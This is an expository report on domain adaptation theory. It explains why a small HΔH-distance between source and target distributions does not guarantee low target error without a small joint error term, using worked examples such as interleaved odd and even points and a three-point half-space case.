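# When a small distance between source and target data does not guarantee successful domain adaptation

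## The adaptation problem and the bound that makes closeness look sufficient

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a classifier on one kind of data for use on another. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution, in which case a low error on a large training sample implies a low error on new data. Many real tasks break this assumption. For example, a mail provider may train a spam filter on messages that its current users have marked as spam or not spam, then use it for a new user whose mail is different and who has not marked any messages yet. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used this example in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and reasoned that the more similar the new user's mail is to the current users' mail, the better the filter should work for the new user.

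It is fine to assume as a rule of thumb that adaptation will succeed when the source and target data are close, but a guarantee requires a second condition that nobody can check from the available data. In the best-known error bound, this condition appears as an extra term at the end, where it is easy to forget.

### Two domains, one classifier

The source, S, is the distribution that supplies the labelled training data, and the target, T, is the distribution on which the classifier has to perform. The learner (the algorithm that turns data into a classifier) receives m labelled examples from the source and n unlabelled inputs from the target. Each labelled example is an input x, here a message, with a label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. A domain's input distribution is the distribution of x alone, which here describes how often the user gets invoices, newsletters, or messages in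 Portuguese. The unlabelled mail gives information only about the target's input distribution.

The learner chooses a classifier from a hypothesis class H, for instance all the linear rules that add up a weight for each word in a message and compare the total with a cut-off. The source error of a classifier h, written S(h ≠ y), is the probability that its output differs from the label on a random source example. Its target error, T(h ≠ y), is the same probability for a random target example. For two classifiers h and g, S(h ≠ g) is the probability that they give different outputs on a random source input. This can be estimated from unlabelled data because it doesn't depend on the labels. The risk minimiser of a domain, hₛ for the source and hₜ for the target, is the member of H with the lowest true error there, meaning error on the whole distribution rather than on a sample.

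Adaptation requires some assumption that relates the two domains. The usual one is covariate shift, which means that the input distributions differ but the probability of each label given the input is the same in both domains. For spam, this means that if the old users and the new one received the same message, they would be equally likely to mark it as spam. This is restrictive, since one person may want a newsletter that another considers junk. It also makes the problem easier, because the rule to learn stays the same when the input distribution changes.

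### A distance that unlabelled data can reveal

The strictest way to compare S and T is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two input distributions give to any event. Under covariate shift, a small total variation distance is enough to keep the target error of h close to its source error. The chance that h errs on a given input x depends only on x and on a labelling rule that both domains share. The source and target errors are therefore averages of the same function over the two input distributions. Because that function takes values between 0 and 1, the two errors cannot differ by more than the total variation distance.

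Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this sort and then set it aside for two reasons. First, nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of continuous data share no points, so the event "x is one of the sampled source inputs" has frequency 1 in the source sample and 0 in the target sample, even when S and T are identical. Second, total variation is needlessly strict because it takes the maximum over all events, including many unrelated to any classifier the learner could choose.

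Their replacement keeps only the regions where two members of H disagree. The HΔH-distance, d for short, is

d = 2 × the largest value of |S(h ≠ g) − T(h ≠ g)| over all pairs h, g in H.

Papers differ on whether to include the leading 2 in the definition of d. With it, d runs from 0 to 2 and the error bounds contain d/2. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) omits both the 2 and the ½, which gives the same bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) omits the 2 but prints the bound with the ½, so its distance term, read literally, is half what it should be. This report uses the 2010 convention, with a 2 in the definition and d/2 in the bound.

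For example, consider threshold classifiers on the line, which output 1 for inputs below some t and 0 otherwise. Two of them, with thresholds a < b, disagree exactly on the inputs from a up to but not including b, so the disagreement regions are intervals. Suppose the source data come from an instrument whose readings are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target data come from an instrument that is identical except that it rounds every reading up to the next hundredth. T then puts probability 0.01 on each of the points 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The interval from 0 up to but not including 0.01 has source probability 0.01 and target probability 0, a difference of 0.01. No interval has a larger difference, because for every x the source probability of a reading below x exceeds the target probability by between 0 and 0.01, and the gap for an interval is the difference between two such numbers.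 The distance d is twice the largest difference, or 0.02.

The total variation distance between the same two instruments is 1, its maximum, because the event "the reading is a whole number of hundredths" has probability 0 under S and 1 under T. But no two threshold classifiers disagree on a set like that, and if a threshold also determines the labels, any threshold classifier does almost equally well on both instruments. For someone who uses only threshold classifiers, 0.02 therefore looks like the sensible distance to use.

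The other attraction is that samples suffice to estimate d, provided H has finite VC dimension. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1: a threshold can give a single point either label, but of two points it can never give 0 to the left one and 1 to the right one. For half-planes in the plane it is 3. If H has finite VC dimension then so does the class of its disagreement regions. Write V for the latter. Ben-David and colleagues adapted an earlier result to show that with n unlabelled inputs from each domain, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

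d ≤ (d measured on the samples) + 4 √( (V log(2n) + log(2/δ)) / n ).

For threshold classifiers, the regions are intervals and V is 2. With natural logarithms and 95% confidence, the true d is at most about 0.19 above the measured d when there are ten thousand inputs from each domain, and at most about 0.02 above it when there are a million from each. This margin shrinks slowly, but the guarantee holds for any S and T and requires no labels.

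For richer classes, one can measure the distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs, labeled 0, from target inputs, labeled 1. If the best classifier built from disagreement regions and their complements has error e on this task, the measured distance is 2(1 − 2e). The distance is 0 when the domains are indistinguishable (e = ½) and 2 when the classifier separates them perfectly. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for linear rules, so in practice people train an ordinary one. The result then underestimates d, whereas a guarantee would need an overestimate.

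### The bound and its proof

One more quantity completes the bound. Let g be the member of H with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and call that sum the joint error, λ. A small λ means that some single classifier in H does well in both domains. Then for every h in H,

T(h ≠ y) ≤ S(h ≠ y) + d/2 + λ.

In words, the target error is at most the source error plus half the distance plus the joint error. The proof takes three steps. If h gets an example wrong, then either g gets it wrong too or h and g disagree on it. Applied to the target, this gives

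T(h ≠ y) ≤ T(g ≠ y) + T(h ≠ g).

Both h and g belong to H, so the region where they disagree is one of those in the definition of d, and its probability changes by at most d/2 between the domains:

T(h ≠ y) ≤ T(g ≠ y) + S(h ≠ g) + d/2.

On the source, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

T(h ≠ y) ≤ T(g ≠ y) + S(h ≠ y) + S(g ≠ y) + d/2.

The two errors of g add up to λ, and that is the bound.

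The argument does not assume covariate shift. The joint error λ accounts for labeling problems of two kinds: the domains may follow different rules, or they may share a rule that H cannot express. If they share a rule that belongs to H, λ is zero and the source and target errors of any classifier in H differ by at most d/2, so a small distance ensures that a classifier with low source error also has low target error.

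The 2006 paper stated the inequality with a different distance, taken over the regions where a single classifier outputs 1, and this version can fail. Suppose H contains two spam filters, one that flags every message with a link and one that flags every message with an attachment. Half of the source mail has both and half has neither. Half of the target mail has only a link and half has only an attachment. Each filter flags half of the mail in either domain, so the single-classifier distance is zero. Suppose also that, in both domains, a message is spam exactly when it has a link. The link filter is then perfect in both domains, so λ is zero too, but the attachment filter has source error 0 and target error 1. The 2010 version of the theorem is correct because it uses the HΔH-distance, which is taken over the regions where two classifiers disagree. The two filters never disagree on source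 mail and always disagree on target mail, so d/2 is 1.

### A second bound, with two risk minimisers

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory beyond counting mistakes. Their discrepancy is the largest change, from S to T, in the expected loss between two members of H, where the loss can be squared error or some other penalty. For 0-1 loss, which charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy equals d/2. Their bound holds for any symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. For 0-1 loss it reads

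T(h ≠ y) ≤ T(hₜ ≠ y) + S(h ≠ hₛ) + d/2 + S(hₛ ≠ hₜ).

The first term is the lowest target error that any classifier in H can achieve. The other three bound the extra target error from training on the source. They measure how far h is from the best source classifier, how far apart the two input distributions are, and how much the two risk minimisers disagree. The proof is similar. The target error of h is at most T(hₜ ≠ y) + T(h ≠ hₜ). Replacing T with S in the second term adds at most d/2, and S(h ≠ hₜ) is at most S(h ≠ hₛ) + S(hₛ ≠ hₜ).

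The bound of Mansour and colleagues can be much tighter than the earlier one. Suppose the input distributions are identical, one classifier is best in both domains with an error of 10% in each, and the learner finds it. Its target error is 10%, which is exactly what the bound of Mansour and colleagues gives. The earlier bound gives 30%, because it adds the joint error of 20% to the source error of 10%. The earlier bound can be tighter when hₛ and hₜ have nearly the same target error but make their mistakes on different inputs, so that they disagree often. Neither bound is always tighter, and neither shows that closeness is sufficient, because the last term in each depends on which classifiers are good on the target.

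### What the learner can estimate

The learner can estimate two of the three terms in the first bound. The m labelled source examples give an estimate of the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both domains give an estimate of d, but these data do not determine λ. Suppose a new user's mail has the same input distribution as the source. If she labels it as everyone else does, and some filter in H is perfect, λ is 0. If she gives every message the opposite label, each filter's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. In both cases the distance is zero and the learner has the same data.

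Covariate shift rules out this particular user, but it does not reveal λ, which may depend on the labels of inputs that rarely or never appear in the source data. Estimating λ requires estimating a target error, which takes target labels, and with enough of those, as Ben-David and colleagues remarked in 2010, "we would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place". The second bound has the same problem, since finding hₜ also requires target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists the bounds known by then and marks these two, along with most of the later ones, as containing a term that cannot be estimated from data of this kind.

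The inequality has two terms that can be measured, source error and distance, and one that can't, λ, which makes it easy to focus on the first two. Ben-David and colleagues did so when they introduced it in 2006, assuming that λ is small for any reasonable choice of features. That left source error and distance as "the two main terms of interest", and they concluded that good features make both low at once. They acknowledged that one can construct a labelling rule that agrees with some member of H on the source and is far from all of H on the target, but they did not believe such cases occur in realistic problems when H is rich enough. That may well be true of many problems, but it is an assumption that the theorem does not prove.

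Their experiment gave the belief some support. They trained a part-of-speech tagger (a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on) on *Wall Street Journal* text and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features.

| Features | Training loss on source | Estimated distance (0 to 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projections | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
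| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning, a method that describes words by how they co-occur with features common to both domains, kept both terms low and had the lowest target error. The table has only three rows, but in them distance is a poor guide to target error. Cutting the distance from near its maximum to about a ninth of that lowered the error by less than four points, while random projections, at almost the same reduced distance, had more than twice the error. The 2010 sentiment experiments, on Amazon product reviews, dropped λ as negligible, on the sensible assumption that a classifier that gives positive weight to words of praise and negative weight to words of complaint should work for every product. Even so, the estimated distance between books and DVDs was by itself well above ½, so the bound's numerical value was not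 useful there.

An assumption about λ became the basis for a training method. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, concluded from the theorem that a learner should minimise a trade-off between source error and estimated distance, and built a network that learns features accordingly. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) calls λ an "irreducible constant error" and infers that reducing the other two terms reduces the target error. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026) likewise treats target error as controlled once source error and discrepancy are both small.

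The inference is not valid. Lowering an upper bound does not have to lower the quantity underneath it, and λ is constant only while the features stay fixed; as Johansson and colleagues noted, it can grow while a method is aligning them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the objection well: when the best shared classifier is bad, no amount of alignment between the inputs can make the target error small. Strictly, that holds for a learner that also keeps its source error low, and the reason is a second inequality, which follows at once from the definition of λ. No member of H has source and target errors that add up to less than λ, so

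T(h ≠ y) ≥ λ − S(h ≠ y).

Suppose a learner follows the recipe perfectly and reduces both the source error and the distance to zero. The upper and lower bounds on its target error then both equal λ, so the target error is exactly λ, the one term the recipe leaves out. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even covariate shift and a small distance together do not guarantee a low target error.

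## Interleaved points: almost no distance, and a failure no algorithm can avoid

The construction behind that theorem alternates source and target points along a line. Ben David and colleagues pick a small spacing ξ and mark its multiples between 0 and 1. The source is uniform over the odd multiples (ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on), and all its labels are 0. The target is uniform over the even multiples (0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on), and all its labels are 1. H is again the class of threshold classifiers, which output 1 below a threshold t and 0 otherwise. In the paper's figure, ξ is 2/23, so each domain has six points, from 0 to 10ξ for the target and from ξ to 11ξ for the source.

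Each domain is easy to classify by itself, since the threshold t = 0 labels every source point correctly and t = 1 labels every target point correctly. The only difficulty is adapting from source to target.

### The distance and the joint error

Suppose each domain has N points and, as in the figure, the points alternate from left to right, starting with a target point and ending with a source point.

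As before, two thresholds disagree on an interval. Because the points alternate, it contains equal numbers of source and target points, or one more of one kind than of the other. Its source and target probabilities therefore differ by at most 1/N, and an interval around a single point reaches that difference. The distance is twice this:

d = 2/N.

For the joint error, take a threshold with k target points below it. It gives the wrong label to the N − k target points that are not below it. It also gives the wrong label to every source point below it, and if k is at least 1 there are at least k − 1 of those, one in each gap between neighbouring target points. That makes at least (k − 1) + (N − k) = N − 1 mistakes in total, whatever k is. A threshold just to the right of a target point makes exactly that many. If k is 0, the threshold gets all N target points wrong, which is worse. So

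λ = 1 − 1/N.

Moving the threshold right past one more source point and one more target point misclassifies the source point and corrects the target point, so the total error never falls.

With six points per domain, as in the figure, the distance d is 1/3 and the joint error λ is 5/6. With a thousand points per domain, spaced about 0.0005 apart, d is 0.002 and λ is 0.999. As the points get denser, d goes to 0 and λ goes to 1.

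Now suppose that the learner trains on the source. Every threshold at or below ξ has source error 0, so all of them are source risk minimisers. The threshold t = 0 outputs 0 everywhere and is wrong on the entire target. A threshold a little above 0 gets the target point at 0 right and all the others wrong, for a target error of 1 − 1/N. For both of them the first bound gives

T(h ≠ y) ≤ 0 + 1/N + (1 − 1/N) = 1,

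which holds with equality for t = 0. The lower bound, λ minus the source error, is 1 − 1/N, and the other threshold meets that one exactly. So neither inequality has any slack here. With N = 1000, a classifier with a perfect source record and a distance of 0.002 between the domains gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target points wrong.

Mansour and colleagues' bound gives the same total for t = 0. Its term for disagreement between the two risk minimisers, S(hₛ ≠ hₜ), is at least 1 − 1/N, because a threshold that outputs 1 on every target point also outputs 1 on all the source points between them.

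Ben David and colleagues give simpler values, d = ξ and λ = 1 − ξ. Since N is about 1/(2ξ), the exact distance is close to 4ξ and the exact joint error is close to 1 − 2ξ, so the paper has dropped constant factors. For the six-point figure, d is 0.33 rather than 0.09, and λ is 0.83 rather than 0.91. The argument still holds because both versions have the same limits as ξ shrinks. But checking the bound requires the exact values, because the printed ones give d/2 + λ = 1 − ξ/2, which is slightly less than the target error of 1 that it is supposed to bound.

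### Why neither assumption catches the problem

Covariate shift holds here because a single rule, "1 on even multiples and 0 on odd multiples", produces the labels in both domains. But it holds trivially, since the domains share no inputs. It would hold for any labels on the even points, so the assumption does not restrict the target labels.

The distance fails here for a different reason. The event "x is an even multiple of ξ" has probability 0 under the source and 1 under the target, so the total variation distance between the two input distributions is 1, the maximum. But d compares the distributions only on intervals, and no interval contains all the even points and none of the odd ones.

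The earlier example of two measuring instruments, one of which rounded its readings up, also had a distance near zero and a total variation distance of 1. Relying on the smaller value was sensible there, because a threshold determined the labels and the rounding had almost no effect on them. Here the labels depend on exactly the property that intervals cannot detect. A learner cannot use the unlabelled data to distinguish the two situations. It can detect from the samples that all the target inputs are even multiples and all the source inputs are odd ones, but it cannot determine whether being even affects the label.

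Suppose we add the missing rule, "1 on even multiples and 0 on odd multiples", to H. That rule is perfect in both domains, so λ drops from 1 − 1/N to 0. But it disagrees with the threshold t = 0 exactly on the even points, so d rises from 2/N to its maximum of 2. The sum d/2 + λ remains 1, but the large term is now d, which the learner can measure.

### What it means for a condition to suffice

So far the example shows only that training on the source can fail. The bounds apply to that procedure, and λ might appear in them because the procedure ignores the unlabelled target inputs when it chooses a classifier. Ben-David (2012), in the lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, calls such learners conservative and remarks that their guarantees really indicate when domain adaptation is not needed. A learner that uses the target inputs to choose its classifier might succeed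 without a small λ. Ruling this out requires a result about every possible learner, which first requires a definition.

Ben David and colleagues define a learner as any function that takes m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier. The classifier need not belong to H, and computation time is unlimited. Given an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, the learner succeeds on a pair of domains if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the classifier's target error is at most ε above the lowest target error in H.

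A condition suffices for domain adaptation if there is one learner that, for every ε and δ, succeeds on every pair of domains meeting the condition when given samples of some fixed sizes m and n. These sizes may depend on ε and δ but not on the pair, because a guarantee has to specify in advance how much data to collect. For a quantity like d, the definition also allows a positive threshold that depends on ε and δ, and the learner has to succeed only on pairs whose distance is below it. Refuting the claim that a small distance suffices therefore requires failures at arbitrarily small distances.

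For every r > 0, the theorem provides a source distribution and a target input distribution with d ≤ r. Then for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, some labeling of the target satisfies covariate shift and gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Only this labeling depends on the learner, m and n.

### Two labellings that produce the same data

The proof uses the same odd and even points, but with two possible targets. The even points are all labeled 1 in one target, as before, and all labeled 0 in the other. Both targets satisfy covariate shift, since the source puts no probability on even points. When N is larger than 2/r, both also have d ≤ r, because d does not depend on labels.

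The learner receives odd points, all labeled 0, and even points without labels. Every possible set of data has the same probability whether the true labels of the even points are all 1 or all 0. Suppose the learner returns a classifier h. If the true labels are all 1, its target error is the fraction of even points on which h outputs 0. If they are all 0, its target error is the fraction on which h outputs 1. These two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

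Every possible set of data therefore leads to an error of at least 1/2 under the labels 1, under the labels 0, or both. The probabilities of these two events add up to at least 1, so one of them has probability at least 1/2. With the corresponding labelling, the learner fails as stated in the theorem. The same argument works for a randomized learner if we count its coin tosses as part of the data.

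Three examples show how little a learner can achieve here. A learner that follows the source labels and outputs 0 everywhere has error 0 if the target labels are 0 and error 1 if they are 1. One that outputs 1 on half of the even points and 0 on the rest always has error 1/2, whichever the labels are. A third tosses a coin and outputs the result everywhere, so it has error 0 half the time and error 1 half the time. More data would not help any of them. With N = 1000 and a few tens of thousands of examples, a learner will almost certainly have seen every source point with its label and every target input, but it still won't know whether the target labels are 0 or 1.

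The following table compares the two cases for N = 1000.

| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data | odd points, label 0 | odd points, label 0 |
| Unlabelled target data | even points | even points |
| Distance d | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Lowest target error in H | 0 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0.999 | 0 |
| Target error of "always 0" | 1 | 0 |
| Target error of "always 1" | 0 | 1 |

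In both cases some threshold has zero target error, so the definition of success requires a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. No learner achieves this in both cases if ε and δ are below 1/2. A constant rule produces the target labels in each case, so the failure is not due to complicated labels.

The joint error is what separates the two columns. If the labels are all 0, the classifier "always 0" is perfect in both domains and λ is 0. If they are all 1, λ is 0.999. A learner who had a promise that λ is small could cross out the middle column, output 0 everywhere and be right. This is how a small distance and a small λ together suffice: a classifier that does nearly as well as possible on the source has source error not much above λ, and so by the first bound its target error is not much above 2λ + d/2. Covariate shift contributes nothing to that argument. Ben David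 and colleagues conclude that the assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, and Redko and colleagues agree that it can't replace either of the other two and becomes redundant when both hold. (The remaining combination, covariate shift with a small λ but a large distance, fails as well, by another theorem in the same paper.)

### What the theorem does not rule out

The paper describes the result as the necessity of a small λ, meaning that the other assumptions do not guarantee success without it. Adaptation can still succeed when λ is large if the learner has other knowledge about the labels. Suppose the learner knows from other information that the target labels are always the opposite of the source labels. Then λ is 0.999, as large as in the table, but the learner gets every target input right by outputting 1.

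A single labelled target example would also be enough here, since it would show whether the target labels are all 1s or all 0s. The theorem depends on having no target labels. Ben David and colleagues leave the case of a few target labels to later work, and Redko and colleagues warn that the situation may then be drastically different.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analyses like this one put too much weight on tasks that are hard but rare. They suppose instead that the task is drawn at random from a distribution the learner knows, and they judge the learner by its average target error. For the odd and even points, let q be the probability that the target labels are all 1 rather than all 0. The data are the same in both cases, so seeing them does not change q. Outputting 0 on a target input is wrong with probability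 q, and outputting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − q. The best learner therefore picks the likelier label everywhere, and its average error is the smaller of q and 1 − q.

If q is 1/2, the average error is 1/2 and the pessimistic conclusion holds. If the labels flip in only one task out of a hundred, a learner who trusts the source has an average error of just 0.01. I think most real tasks are closer to the second case, which is presumably why adaptation so often works.

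But q depends on how labels behave across domains, and neither the distance nor covariate shift determines it. Assuming that q is small is much like assuming that λ is small, and it needs justification.

### From thresholds to any class of finite VC dimension

Thresholds are a very simple class, but Ben David and colleagues state the theorem for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. This includes every class of finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs. Their proof sketch covers only thresholds. In the general case, a random split can replace the alternating points.

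Take two classifiers h₀ and h₁ in H that disagree on infinitely many inputs. For thresholds, these can be "always 0" and "always 1". Choose 2M of these inputs and group them arbitrarily into M pairs. For each pair, toss a fair coin to decide which member goes to the source and which to the target. Let S be uniform over the M source points and T uniform over the M target points.

Now fix a region R on which two members of H disagree. If a pair has both members in R, or neither, it adds nothing to S(R) − T(R). If it has exactly one member in R, it adds 1/M or −1/M, depending on the coin. The difference is therefore an average of M independent terms, each between −1 and 1 and each zero on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average strays from its mean, gives

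probability that |S(R) − T(R)| > r/2 ≤ 2 exp(−M r²/8).

This is for one region, and the distance involves all of them. But a class of regions with finite VC dimension V can pick out only a limited number of different subsets of 2M points, at most (2eM/V)^V once 2M is at least V. The probability that any region at all has a difference above r/2 is then at most

2 (2eM/V)^V exp(−M r²/8).

The first factor grows like a power of M and the last one shrinks exponentially, so for large M the product is below 1. Some outcome of the coin tosses must then give d ≤ r. *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (2017) states a sharper theorem about random subsets, which shows that a number of points proportional to V/r² is enough.

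Random splits use more points than necessary. For thresholds and a distance of 0.1, the argument above requires about 18,000 points in each domain, while alternating points achieve the same distance with 20. *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) is a book on colouring points with two colours so that every set in a given family gets nearly equal amounts of each. It describes the search for colourings that do better than random ones as a major theme of the field. The theorem only requires that a split exists, so the extra points do not affect it.

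The labels work as before. Let h₀ label the source, and let either h₀ or h₁ label the target. The learner's data are the same in both cases, and since h₀ and h₁ differ on every target point, the two possible errors of any output again add up to 1. If h₀ labels the target, λ is 0. If h₁ does, take any g in H. Both g and h₀ belong to H, so the probability that they disagree changes by at most d/2 between the domains, and

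S(g ≠ h₀) + T(g ≠ h₁) ≥ T(g ≠ h₀) − d/2 + T(g ≠ h₁) = 1 − d/2.

So λ is at least 1 − d/2, which for the alternating points is the familiar 1 − 1/N.

The published statement does not require that two members of H disagree on infinitely many inputs, but it needs some such condition. If H contains a single classifier, a learner can return that classifier and always match the best target error in H. Its error may well exceed 1/2, as the theorem says, but the learner still succeeds under the definition.

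The failure also depends on H having finite VC dimension. If H could label every finite set of points in every possible way, some pair of its members would disagree on exactly the target points, and d would be 2 for any two finite sets with no point in common. When the VC dimension is finite, a richer class only forces the adversary to use more points. Adding the even-odd rule to the thresholds made d large for one arrangement, but the enlarged class still has finite VC dimension, so the adversary can choose another arrangement for which d is small.

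### The objection that the domains share no inputs

This failure may seem obvious, since the source never shows the learner a labelled target input and the learner therefore can't know the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a proposition. Suppose some region A has source probability 0 and positive target probability, and nothing constrains the target labels there. Then two targets can agree with everything in the source data and have opposite labels on A, so no learner that uses only source data can guarantee a low error on both.

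The proof is the two-labellings argument confined to A. It still holds if the learner also sees unlabelled target inputs, because these are the same for both targets. The two errors on A add up to T(A), so one of them is at least T(A)/2. The proposition does not involve the distance d. The theorem adds that A can contain the whole target even when d is arbitrarily close to zero, so a small d does not imply that the source covers the target.

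Much work on covariate shift requires overlap, meaning that every region with positive target probability also has positive source probability. Ben David and colleagues reply that giving a very small source weight to each point that had none does not change the phenomenon. They are right, with one qualification, which follows from the calculation.

Suppose the source puts a total probability η on the even points, spread uniformly, and the remaining 1 − η on the odd points. Any even point in the source sample has its true label, so a learner who sees one can now tell the two cases apart. The distance becomes (1 − η) × 2/N. The joint error becomes (1 − η)(1 − 1/N) when the even points have the label 1, and is still 0 when they have the label 0. For small η, these values are almost the same as before.

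The probability that m labelled source examples include no even point is (1 − η)^m. When that happens, the data are again the same in both cases, and the earlier argument applies. So for one of the two labellings the learner has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least

½ (1 − η)^m.

With η = 0.001 and a hundred labelled examples, this is 0.45. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,300 labelled examples, or about 2.3 million if η is one in a million. The number needed grows like 1/η, and unlabelled target inputs do not reduce it.

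For a fixed η, then, a large enough sample solves this problem, so the strong form of the theorem, in which the same two input distributions make learning fail at every sample size, no longer holds. But covariate shift, a small distance and overlap with no minimum amount are still not sufficient together, because the definition requires sample sizes that work for every pair of domains meeting the condition. For any sample size m, there is an η so small that the sample will probably miss the even points.

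Even when two distributions overlap, samples drawn from them may share no inputs. Ben David and colleagues point out that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both. Any labels on the two samples are then consistent with covariate shift, just as they are for the odd and even points. Mail is an example, since two users rarely receive exactly the same message. To learn anything about one message from another, the learner needs some reason to think that similar inputs have similar labels. The alternating rule violates this assumption as badly as possible, because it gives neighbouring points opposite labels.

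The obvious repair is to demand a minimum amount of overlap. Let C be the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over all the individual inputs, which is η in the modified example. Ben-David notes that under covariate shift every classifier then satisfies

T(h ≠ y) ≤ S(h ≠ y) / C,

because no input can count for more than 1/C times as much in the target as it does in the source. If C is 1/2 and the source error is 1%, the target error is at most 2%. This needs no λ and no distance. It does need a source error that is small compared with C, and even with C at 1/2 that can take an unreasonable amount of data, as Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012).

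Sometimes no amount of data is enough, because no member of H has a small source error. In the modified example with even points labelled 1 and η below 1/2, the best threshold for the source lies just above 0. It labels the odd points and the point at 0 correctly and all the other even points incorrectly, so its source error is η(1 − 1/N). Dividing this by C = η gives exactly its target error, 1 − 1/N. A learner that picks the threshold with the lowest source error will choose this one even with unlimited labelled data, although the threshold t = 1 has zero target error.

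## One labelling rule, two best classifiers: covariate shift when the class is too simple

More data cannot help the learner in that last case, because no threshold matches the labelling rule everywhere. The learner picks the threshold whose mistakes are rarest in the source, but those mistakes are common in the target.

Statisticians call a class like this misspecified because it doesn't contain the true labelling rule. That rule outputs the more likely label at each input or, when y is a number, the average value of y there. H is well-specified if it contains the rule.

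Under covariate shift, the true rule is the same in both domains, and it is the best classifier in both if H contains it. It has the lowest possible chance of error at every input, so it also has the lowest average error, however often each input occurs. A misspecified class doesn't contain the true rule. Each of its classifiers is wrong at some inputs, and a mistake at a common input adds more to the average error than one at a rare input. The best classifier in the class can therefore change with the input distribution, even though the labelling rule stays the same. It doesn't have to change, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states only that the risk minimisers for the two domains may differ.

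Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out the consequences for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. With large samples, ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal if the model is well-specified, but if the model is misspecified, it is better to use importance weighting, which weights each source example by the ratio of target density to source density at its input. With moderate samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and these ratios. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), their exact position depends on features of the problem that the learner does not know, including how badly misspecified the model is.

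### Three points that no half-space can label

*Domain Adaptation – Can Quantity Compensate for Quality?* (Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner, 2012) gives an example with three inputs: a point x, the origin, and the point z = −x. Both x and z have the label 1, and the origin has the label 0. H is the class of half-spaces, which output 1 on one side of a straight boundary and 0 on the other. The source gives each point probability 1/3. The target gives probability 1/2 to the origin and 1/2 to either x or z.

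A half-space that contains both x and z also contains everything on the line between them, including the origin. So no half-space labels all three points correctly. There are six ways in which a half-space can divide the points:

| Points given the label 1 | Source error | Error if the target is x and the origin | Error if the target is z and the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| z | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
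| x, z and the origin | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| none | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x and the origin | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| z and the origin | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

For each target, some half-space makes no errors, but every half-space has an error of at least 1/2 on at least one of the two targets. The source data are the same whichever target applies. So a learner that sees only those data and must return a half-space will, for at least one of the targets, have an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This is true even if the learner is randomized, and for any number of source examples.

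The source gives every target point at least two thirds of its target probability, so C is 2/3 and poor coverage isn't the problem. The inequality T(h ≠ y) ≤ S(h ≠ y)/C then limits the target error of a source risk minimiser to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and an unlucky choice of minimiser has exactly this error.

The argument resembles the one for the odd and even points, but in that example the learner lacked the target labels, and unlabelled inputs did not help. Here the source data include every point's label, so the learner only needs to know which point it can misclassify without increasing its target error. A single unlabelled target input at x or z is enough to determine this, and ten target inputs will include at least one with probability 1023/1024. The learner can then ignore the source examples at the point that has zero probability under the target and fit the other two points perfectly.

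A learner that could return any classifier would not need even this, since it could memorise the three labels. Misspecification is a problem for learners that have to stay inside H or have too many possible inputs to memorise.

### What a small total variation distance buys

The two domains in the three-point case are not close. Their total variation distance is 1/3, because a point with probability 1/3 under the source has probability zero under the target. When the distance is small, misspecification can do much less harm, at least under 0-1 loss.

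Write τ for the total variation distance. Under covariate shift, the source and target errors of any classifier differ by at most τ. Applying this once to hₛ and once to hₜ gives

T(hₛ ≠ y) ≤ S(hₛ ≠ y) + τ ≤ S(hₜ ≠ y) + τ ≤ T(hₜ ≠ y) + 2τ.

The outer steps switch between source and target error, and each adds at most τ. The middle step holds because hₛ has the lowest source error in H, so hₜ can't have a lower one. The inequality has no λ term and holds however badly misspecified H is. If τ is 0.01, training on the source gives a target error at most two percentage points above the lowest that any classifier in H can achieve.

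In *Lecture 2*, Feng and Tian (2024) give a version for finite samples. It adds a term for the error of learning from m examples, which shrinks like 1/√m, and a term for any difference between the two domains' labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift.

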